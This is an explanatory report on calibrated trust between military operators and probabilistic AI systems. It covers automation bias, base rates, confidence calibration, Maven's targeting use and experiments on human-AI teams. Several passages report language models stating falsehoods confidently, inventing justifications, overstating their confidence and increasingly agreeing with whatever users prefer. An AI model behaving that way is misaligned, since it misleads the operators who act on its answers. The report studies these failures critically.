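# Calibrated trust and operator responsibility when military personnel work with probabilistic AI systems

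## What calibrated trust means and where the military uses these systems

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a machine performs in each condition of use. The term comes from research on people who supervise automated equipment in cockpits, factories and control rooms. Armed forces have adopted it because their personnel increasingly act on the outputs of AI-enabled systems. These are military systems in which a machine-learning model performs at least one function. The model learns its procedure from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its outputs are probabilistic, meaning that each is a best estimate under uncertainty, and a wrong output can look as plausible as a right one.

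An analyst might be watching drone video when a classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, draws a box round a truck on a dirt road and labels it "hostile". She has a minute to accept or reject the label. If she accepts it, the truck goes on a list of possible targets. The operator is the person who uses the system's output, in this case the analyst and not the commander who authorised the system's use.

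Her decision involves four separate concepts. Trustworthiness is how often the classifier labels trucks correctly from this height, in this light and in this region. Trust is her belief that she can depend on the label when something is at stake. Reliance is what she does, in this case pressing accept or reject. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the result if the label was wrong.

Trust, reliance and responsibility are distinct, though people often confuse them. The analyst may distrust the classifier but accept its label because she has run out of time. She may also trust it but reject the label because her orders require a second source. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes a similar gap between operators' many stated reasons for not trusting AI and research on new software, which finds that people rely on it freely,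 sometimes recklessly. Responsibility can also extend beyond the person who accepts the label. If a test report overstated the classifier's record, or a commander used it in a region where it had not been tried, the analyst's trust may have been reasonable given the information she had, and other people bear some of the responsibility.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats trust as a human trait that varies with experience, training and personality, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. It puts effective performance first among the qualities of a trustworthy system, which also include safety, security, the ability to report problems the system cannot handle, and several others.

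### Overtrust, undertrust and the errors they produce

Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. The characteristic error of overtrust is automation bias, which means following a system's output when it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing something because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The analyst commits the first if she accepts the label "hostile" for a farmer's truck, and the second if she misses a rocket launcher because she is relying on the system to draw a box round it. The characteristic error of undertrust is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's output when following it would have been better, as when the analyst rejects a correct label. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that people can do this even when they have evidence that the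 algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives.

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines automation bias as a tendency to consistently overestimate *or underestimate* the dependability of automated systems. Most researchers use the term only for overtrust, so anyone who reads "automation bias" in a US test document has to check whether it refers to overtrust or undertrust.

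A single mistake does not prove that trust was badly calibrated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier is right 95 times in 100 over open desert by day but only 60 times in 100 among trees at dusk. An analyst who accepts a wrong label in the desert, with no visible sign of trouble, makes an error of commission even though her trust matched the system's reliability. Another analyst who assumes the classifier is right 80 times in 100 everywhere is close to its average over an equal mix of the two settings, but she trusts it too little in the desert and too much among the trees. Trust therefore has to match reliability in each condition, and neither a single outcome nor an overall average can show whether it does.

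### From Lee and See to the Pentagon's standard

The usual starting point for this way of thinking is *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They defined calibration as the match between that trust and what the automation can do.

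Lee and See also defined resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and the analyst who says "four in five" everywhere has almost none. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole. They gave three bases for trust: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The distinction matters for the truck because a good record last month supports trust, but if the designers built the classifier to find tanks, the analyst can learn little about trucks from its record on tanks.

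The Department of Defense now uses a version of calibrated trust based on behavior, in which an operator's reliance should match the system's performance. Lee and See had argued that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because reliance also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. Testers can measure behavior by counting how often an operator accepts right and wrong labels, whereas they have to infer belief or ask about it in questionnaires. However, an analyst under orders to accept every label would look well calibrated while the classifier did well, and would keep accepting labels when it began to do badly. To predict what will happen then, a tester needs some evidence about what the operator believes and why.

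In 2023 the Department of Defense set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes one part of the center's work, in which an Army laboratory collected trust measurements from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, simulations and force-on-force trials with AI-enabled armaments. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists calibrated trust among the things to test early, while design changes are still cheap, but its glossary has no entry for the term.

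Diplomats have been more concerned with overtrust. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to reduce the risk of automation bias by training personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do. Kahn and colleagues find this emphasis understandable because AI errors tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns, but they think aversion to AI can do as much harm.

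### The kinds of system at issue

Image classifiers are the simplest case. They label something the operator can also see, so she can at least look for herself if the picture is clear enough and she has time. The label may come with a confidence score, but the score does not necessarily match how often such labels are right.

Decision support systems give a person information or recommendations but leave the decision to them. As examples, Kahn and colleagues cite Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used, amid controversy, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which Ukrainian forces use to combine and query battlefield data. The output of such a system is harder to check than a label, because it may draw on dozens of sources that the operator never sees side by side. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest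 on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A flying time and an estimate of the enemy's next move therefore deserve very different degrees of trust, although both can appear on the same screen.

More recently, the military has also started using language models, which produce text in response to requests in ordinary language. Analysts use them to query intelligence, summarise documents and look for patterns. CSET warns that the models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it. A confident tone removes a cue people rely on with human colleagues, who tend to hesitate when unsure.

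People who use weapons with autonomous functions decide earlier whether to rely on the machine. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems distinguishes three arrangements. A human in the loop must approve or reject each recommendation, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in only when necessary, and with a human out of the loop, the system acts without oversight. One system may pass through all three in a single mission. The analyst with the truck is in the loop and decides label by label whether to rely on the system. An operator on the loop relies on it mostly by not intervening, so errors of omission are the greater danger.

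### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent US example is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery automatically. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

The fullest public description of the Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The platform combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the imagery and mark each potential target with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for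 validating the labels.

The user can do the rest on the same screen. She selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. She compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the effects through the same sensor feeds. Pentagon officials say this work once took eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow, but each gave someone a chance to check the detection again.

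A further layer of language models answers questions in ordinary language, works on documents that users upload, and searches thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. As of spring 2026, these functions ran on Anthropic's Claude. By then, Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their defence products. Palantir says its software can run on different models. This matters for calibrated trust because a new model can change how often the answers are right and how they go wrong, while the operator's screen stays the same. The trust she built up using the old model may not fit the new one.

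The best-known claim about Maven is that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS quotes this assessment, which comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of CSET. It compares staffing in an exercise with staffing in a war, and does not show that 20 people catch as many of the machine's mistakes as 2,000 would. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study but report a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, rather than in personnel.

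Maven's largest test so far has been the war with Iran. The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, the day a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

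Officials and the manufacturer say that people stay in charge throughout. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying in March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to the Reuters report that Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Neither statement addresses how well people decide at that pace. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed, staffing and volume. None of these figures measures how many wrong or right labels the operators rejected.

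Use of Maven has spread quickly. By March 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs operations in a region or a field such as cyber) already had it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. At the conference Harper covered, a senior official said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. At least half of them had therefore been using Maven for less than nine months. On 1 October a new licence opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

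### How the military tests such systems

A system normally goes through developmental and operational testing before a US service fields it. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system, to find limits and faults while there is time to fix them. It covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware and software, and it checks the product against the contract, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). In operational testing, representative users work with the system under realistic mission conditions to find out whether they can do the job with it. For the truck classifier, a developmental test would measure how often the labels are right, and an operational test would measure how often analysts are right when they use the labels under time pressure.

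Both depend on a concept of employment, which states how and where a unit should use the system, who should use it, and what checks should apply. A classifier that is good enough when two analysts review each label may not be good enough when one analyst has only a minute to review it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what an AI-enabled system does, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. However, the manual as issued in December 2024 excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. By the spring of 2026, Maven's users were putting questions to a language model during a war.

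## What a probabilistic output tells an operator

The analyst sees the box round the truck but not most of the steps that produced it. The drone's camera turns the scene into a grid of pixels, each of which is one or more numbers for brightness and colour. The classifier is a mathematical function that takes all these numbers and returns a score for each category. Its developers chose a flexible general form for the function, and an algorithm adjusted the parameters until the outputs came close to the labels people had given a large set of example images. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), a paper for military and other non-technical readers, describes the result as an estimate of how probable each category is, given the pixels and the examples. For the truck, the score for "hostile" might be 0.83.

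The software then compares the score with a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. If the threshold is 0.5, the truck gets a labeled box. So does a vehicle that scores 0.51, but not one that scores 0.49. Unless the display also shows the score, the analyst cannot tell whether a boxed vehicle scored far above the threshold or just over it.

Cameras record shape, heat and movement, not hostility. The people who labelled the training images decided which combinations of these to call hostile, and the model reproduces their judgements, including the biased ones.

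### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Suppose the system looks for rocket launchers. A true positive is an alert on a real launcher, and a false positive is an alert on something else, such as a farmer's truck. A true negative is a harmless vehicle that the system leaves unmarked, and a false negative is a launcher that it misses. Testers count these outcomes and use the counts to calculate rates. Recall is the share of real launchers that the system finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and an analyst needs to know it when the system flags an object on her screen.

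Lowering the threshold lets lower scores trigger an alert, so the system finds more launchers but also flags more trucks. Raising it does the reverse. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with recall on one axis and the false-positive rate on the other. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, but improving the curve itself requires a better model.

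The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A ship's crew under missile attack may put up with many false alarms to avoid one miss, while a cell that nominates trucks for air strikes has reason to accept many missed trucks to avoid one wrong nomination. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems therefore cautions against popular summary scores that weight precision and recall equally. It asks testers to find out from the people who will use the system in combat which of the two matters more.

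### The same detector in two places

How often an alert is right depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all objects in an area that are targets.

A hypothetical detector finds 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. In an area where 1% of objects are targets, 10,000 objects include 100 targets and 9,900 other objects. The detector flags 95 of the targets and 198 of the other objects, so only 95 of its 293 alerts, or about 32%, are right. In an area where 20% of objects are targets, 10,000 objects include 2,000 targets and 8,000 other objects. The detector flags 1,900 of the targets and 160 of the other objects, so about 92% of its 2,060 alerts are right.

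In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of alerts that are right is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). The detector is the same in both areas, but the first contains far more harmless objects for each target, and each of them can trigger a false alarm. An analyst who accepts every alert will be right one time in three in the first area and more than nine times in ten in the second.

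As targets become more common, the analyst can depend more on an alert but less on the absence of one. In the first area, the detector leaves 9,707 objects unmarked, of which 5 are targets, or about 1 in 1,900. In the second, it leaves 7,940 unmarked, of which 100 are targets, or about 1 in 79.

Overall accuracy hides all this. The detector classifies 98% of objects correctly in the first area and 97% in the second, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly in the first. The guidebook's example is a terrorism model that always predicts no attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

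A different threshold can make up for some of the difference. The table compares the detector with two other settings, using invented figures.

| Threshold | Targets found | Other objects flagged | Alerts that are right where 1% are targets | Alerts that are right where 20% are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 9% | 71% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 32% | 92% |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 80% | 99% |

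At the high setting, four alerts in five are right even where targets are rare, but the detector misses one target in five.

The arithmetic assumes that the detector performs equally well in both areas and that somebody knows the base rate. In war, the base rate is usually an estimate from other intelligence, and an enemy can change it within hours by moving launchers or setting out decoys.

Errors also accumulate with use. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a classifier for industrial inspection that was right on 95% of single images but had to examine as many as 30 patches on some items. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on such an item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An analyst who reviews 30 labels from an equally accurate classifier should expect one or two to be wrong.

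### When a confidence score is calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other value. Testers cannot check this from a single output; they need many outputs for which they know the right answer.

Testers sort a model's outputs into bins by score, for example all those between 0.7 and 0.8. They then plot each bin's average score on the horizontal axis against the share of its outputs that were right on the vertical axis. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, the points for a calibrated model lie along the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. The expected calibration error summarizes the plot as the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. However, its value depends on how many bins the tester chooses.

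For that reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models. For each output, the tester takes the confidence score, subtracts 1 if the output was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A right output with a confidence score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one with the same score adds 0.81. On average, overstating or understating confidence does not improve the Brier score.

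The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell targets from other objects, and it looks misleadingly good where targets are rare. In the area where 1% of objects are targets, a model that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.01, where 0 is perfect, but it would not help an operator find a launcher.

A score that is calibrated in one place can also be miscalibrated in another. Suppose a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time where 20% of objects are targets. The odds that an object there is a target start at 1 to 4, and an image that scores 0.8 raises them to 4 to 1, a sixteenfold increase. Where only 1% of objects are targets, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same image raises them to 16 to 99. The screen still shows 0.8, but the chance that the object is a target is about 14%. This happens even if targets look the same in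 both places and so do other objects.

The data a system meets in operation often do not resemble its training data, and the score can then be wrong in ways that no formula corrects. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted by an algorithm to 11 data points. The curve stays near the true line where the points are close together but drifts away from it in a wide gap between two points, and nothing in the output marks the difference. Similarly, a classifier trained only on desert images will return a score for a jungle scene, and that score may be high, because the function returns a score for any input.

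Developers usually test a model on data set aside from the original dataset, so a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform on terrain that the dataset never included. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that many techniques for estimating a model's uncertainty need extra computing power and specialist skill, and that systems already on the market often don't include such techniques.

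A system can also face conditions unlike its training data even when it stays in one place. The guidebook uses the term "drift" for the decline in performance when the world changes, a unit uses the model for a new mission, or an adversary adapts. Testers can look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, but this requires the system to record its inputs and outputs. No single mission needs those records, so somebody has to argue for the recording equipment while engineers are still designing the system.

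### Calibrated scores and calibrated operators

An operator can misread even a perfectly calibrated score. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, the pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson imagine a reconnaissance soldier whose pocket drone finds three men a kilometre away. His tablet gives them a 59% chance of being hostile and offers him three options: investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson argue that, depending on temperament and experience, one soldier will treat 59% as a coin toss and another will treat it as a certainty.

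If the score is calibrated, about 41 of every 100 groups that receive it are not hostile. That is a good reason to send the drone closer but a very poor basis for a strike, because a mistaken strike does far more harm than an unnecessary closer look.

Eichler and Thompson also describe how people misjudge forecasts once the outcome is known. Forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton roughly a 70% chance of winning the US presidential election. When she lost, many people decided the models had failed, although an outcome with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. An operator who reasons like this will give up on a sound system after its first visible miss.

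An operator's trust can therefore be well calibrated even when the system's scores are not, and vice versa. If the scores always run ten points too high and the operator has learned to subtract ten, her trust is well calibrated. If the scores are exact but she treats everything above 0.5 as certain, she trusts them too much, so displaying calibrated scores is not enough to calibrate her trust.

### Brittleness and the missing performance envelope

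Base rates and calibration describe how a system performs over many cases. With most older equipment, operators could also expect similar cases to turn out similarly. The guidebook's example is an aircraft, whose performance envelope is the range of altitudes, speeds and weather in which it flies as intended. Inside the envelope, behaviour changes gradually, so a pilot who has flown at 10,000 feet knows a good deal about flying at 10,500. There are exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound, but physics predicts where they occur.

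Many machine-learning models have no such envelope. They can be brittle, meaning that very small changes in the input can produce sharply different outputs. The truck that scores 0.83 in one frame might score 0.2 in the next because a shadow has moved. Failures occur intermittently throughout the operating range, and in most cases no theory predicts where, so a commander cannot avoid them by staying away from the edges of that range.

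This undermines the standard practice of interpolating between test results. Suppose the classifier does well at both 1,000 metres and 2,000 metres. With an aircraft or a gun, testers could reasonably infer how it would perform between those distances. With the classifier, according to the guidebook, interpolation tends to overestimate how predictable the system is and misses the worst failures, which may lie between the tested points. Testers may not even be able to reproduce a failure they have seen, because they cannot recreate the input exactly.

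Average performance is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, and the guidebook calls for testers to measure the two separately. If a model averages 95% accuracy, its errors may confuse one kind of lorry with another, or they may all occur on ambulances seen from above. Developers can train a model to do better in its worst cases, but this usually lowers its average accuracy, so a unit that compares two products by that average may choose the more dangerous one.

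People often use "brittle" to describe several different problems, which *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) separates into variability, stability and robustness. Variability is whether the same input always produces the same output. Stability is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and a classifier with repeatable outputs can still be unstable. Robustness is whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for.

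Larwood and colleagues' simplest case of instability is a light that shows green above 50% and red otherwise, which flickers when the value hovers around 50%. A designer can stop the flicker by keeping the light green until the value falls well below 50%, but more complex systems do not always allow such a fix. In their worked example about air traffic control, software keeps changing its recommended landing sequence, and the controller may start to ignore the recommendations or follow them without understanding them.

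*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas a target recogniser may excel in clear weather and fail in fog or against camouflage. A soldier used to vehicles and radios will therefore read too much into ten correct labels in a row. A large sample of the system's labels from the same conditions does give a fair estimate of how often it errs there, but it cannot show which label will be wrong.

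### Why language models are harder to read

A classifier at least produces a score for each label. A language model generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and the probability it computes for each applies to the wording rather than the claim. "The convoy left at dawn" and "the convoy departed at first light" make the same claim but have different probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold even these probabilities, and the analyst usually receives a fluent paragraph with no score.

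A chatbot's errors can look just like correct answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, describes one of the failures. Asked on 4 August how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Google's Gemini answered 12,210. It had subtracted 2,316 arrivals for July from a running total of 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the running total included 1 August, so the answer covered one day too many. A reader would have to reconstruct the calculation to notice the error.

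An analyst can ask the model how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes the reply as more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Researchers have repeatedly measured how reliable the model's stated confidence is.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of early 2025 were inaccurate and badly calibrated on expert-level questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so subtracting nine points from every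 stated confidence would not correct the errors.

One of the six sets kept the type of question constant and varied only the difficulty. The models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and state the chance that the guess fell within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers checked these estimates against US government life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average estimate was 34%, but the real chance was just under 10%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better over the whole set. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, while the ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%.

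ConfidenceBench tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some about facts that nobody could know without having been there. The models' scores varied widely. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a single human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

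ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is weak, since it is between those two models and their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places. The better evidence for their point is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, the worst result of all, although it was among the newest Google models in the test. Swapping in a newer and cheaper model could therefore make the stated confidence worse.

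Stated confidence is especially unreliable in small models that can run on a laptop. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The probabilities the models assigned to the words in their answers separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence did.

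*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of the models it studied contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and substantially improved calibration by intervening on them. Both results suggest that developers can correct much of this miscalibration. A military customer could do so only with access to the model's internals, which vendors of the leading models seldom give.

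Until then, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) sensibly recommends treating a stated score as one noisy observation. Changing only the wording of the request can shift the score considerably. The paper also distinguishes calibration from correctness. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet four in ten of its answers are wrong. In an intelligence summary, a single score for a whole page also does not identify which sentence is false.

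It may be more useful for a model to decline to answer when it lacks the facts, and the newest models have clearly improved at this. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly for which it gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. In autumn 2026, the highest accuracy was 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

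Both figures matter to someone who acts on the answers. Suppose one model answers 68 questions in 100 correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, a hallucination rate of 50%. Another answers only 55 correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%. Leaving partial answers aside, the first gives 84 answers, of which 16 are wrong, or about one in five. The second gives about 57 answers, of which about two are wrong. An analyst can therefore rely much more on the second model's answers, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

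Repeating a question can expose some errors, because the same model may answer differently on another day. Full Fact found such changes even on simple factual questions. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a test of this weakness that Google launched in November 2026. The test has 544 elementary tasks with text and images, such as naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign, and measures whether a model gets them and slight variations of them right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Models that solve research problems in mathematics therefore still sometimes fail at tasks a child could do, which is one more reason not to judge their reliability on one task by their skill at another.

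An operator's knowledge of these faults also goes out of date. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, first reported by Nature, in which researchers tested 20 language models from 2024 to 2026 for 50 well-known quirks. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared in the newer models, on average about 16 months after they were first described. Three had become stronger, including the tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. Newer models rarely invent the references that an analyst learned to watch for in 2024, but they are more likely to give the answer that a leading question about a truck suggests.

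## How imperfect outputs make results depend on the operator

Suppose a unit receives a classifier that labels trucks correctly nine times in ten, and an analyst is told to check every label. If she catches every error, the unit acts on no wrong labels, but if she catches none, one in ten of the labels it acts on will be wrong. Mission performance depends on both the analyst and the classifier, so the classifier's accuracy alone doesn't predict it. CSET therefore advises commanders to ask what the human and the machine can do as a single system in a given context.

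### The break-even condition

Let p be the system's accuracy. The catch rate, c, is the share of its wrong outputs that the operator detects and corrects. The wrongful rejection rate, w, is the share of its correct outputs that she replaces with a wrong answer. The pair is right when she leaves a correct output alone or corrects a wrong one, so

joint accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c.

She improves on the system alone only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, which means that (1 − p)c must exceed pw.

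An analyst who corrects half of the wrong labels and wrongly rejects one correct label in ten improves on a classifier with 70% accuracy. In every 1,000 labels, she corrects 150 of the 300 wrong ones and spoils 70 of the 700 correct ones, so joint accuracy rises to 78%. With a classifier that is 90% accurate, the same analyst lowers joint accuracy to 86%, because she corrects 50 of the 100 wrong labels but spoils 90 of the 900 correct ones.

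Equivalently, c/w must exceed p/(1 − p). This analyst's catch rate is five times her wrongful rejection rate, so she helps any classifier that is less than about 83% accurate. With a 99% accurate system, her catch rate would have to be more than 99 times her wrongful rejection rate. The newsletter Tech Brew reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against about 84% for human analysts. At 60% accuracy, a checker helps if her catch rate is more than one and a half times her wrongful rejection rate.

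Accuracy weights all errors equally, but few commanders would. If a wrong label that stands does twice as much harm as a correct label that the analyst overturns, her 50 corrections outweigh her 90 mistakes, and her review helps even with the better classifier. The break-even point therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as does the choice of threshold.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version for decisions with two possible answers. If the operator overrides the system only when her own judgement differs from its output, the pair is more accurate than the system alone exactly when most of her overrides are right. A unit that later learns the correct answers can count how many were. Our analyst is right in 150 of her 220 overrides of the weaker classifier, but in only 50 of her 140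 overrides of the better one.

### Evidence from experiments

The formula only tallies results, and only experiments can show what people do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The paper reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

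On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how armed forces describe their decision support systems.

The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the pair performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The break-even condition predicts this direction even if operators' catch rate and wrongful rejection rate stay constant, but at least one of these rates can also change with the task. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which the task varied while the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% stayed the same. People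 alone scored 55% on spotting fake hotel reviews and 81% on classifying birds, while the pair scored 69% and 90%. The pair scored four points below the AI on the reviews, so participants must have wrongly rejected at least 5% of its correct outputs. On the birds, the pair scored 17 points above the AI, which required participants to catch at least 63% of its wrong outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

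Results also depended on the type of task. Pairs showed a loss on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and a gain on creating content such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting the label "hostile" is a decision, while drafting an intelligence summary is closer to creation. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

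Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average cannot predict how any particular pair will do. The average is also not stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

The pattern reappears, however, in newer research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and people checked only a small part of the agents' work. Pairs did better where people and AI handled different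 parts of a task. This is a correlation, but it fits the formula, since a person who does her own part of the work has fewer chances to replace a correct AI output with a wrong one.

Averages like these do not separate the catch rate from the wrongful rejection rate. Both rates can be calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues give for seven clinical studies. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the system's answer and then made a final decision. In five of the studies, the researchers simulated the system.

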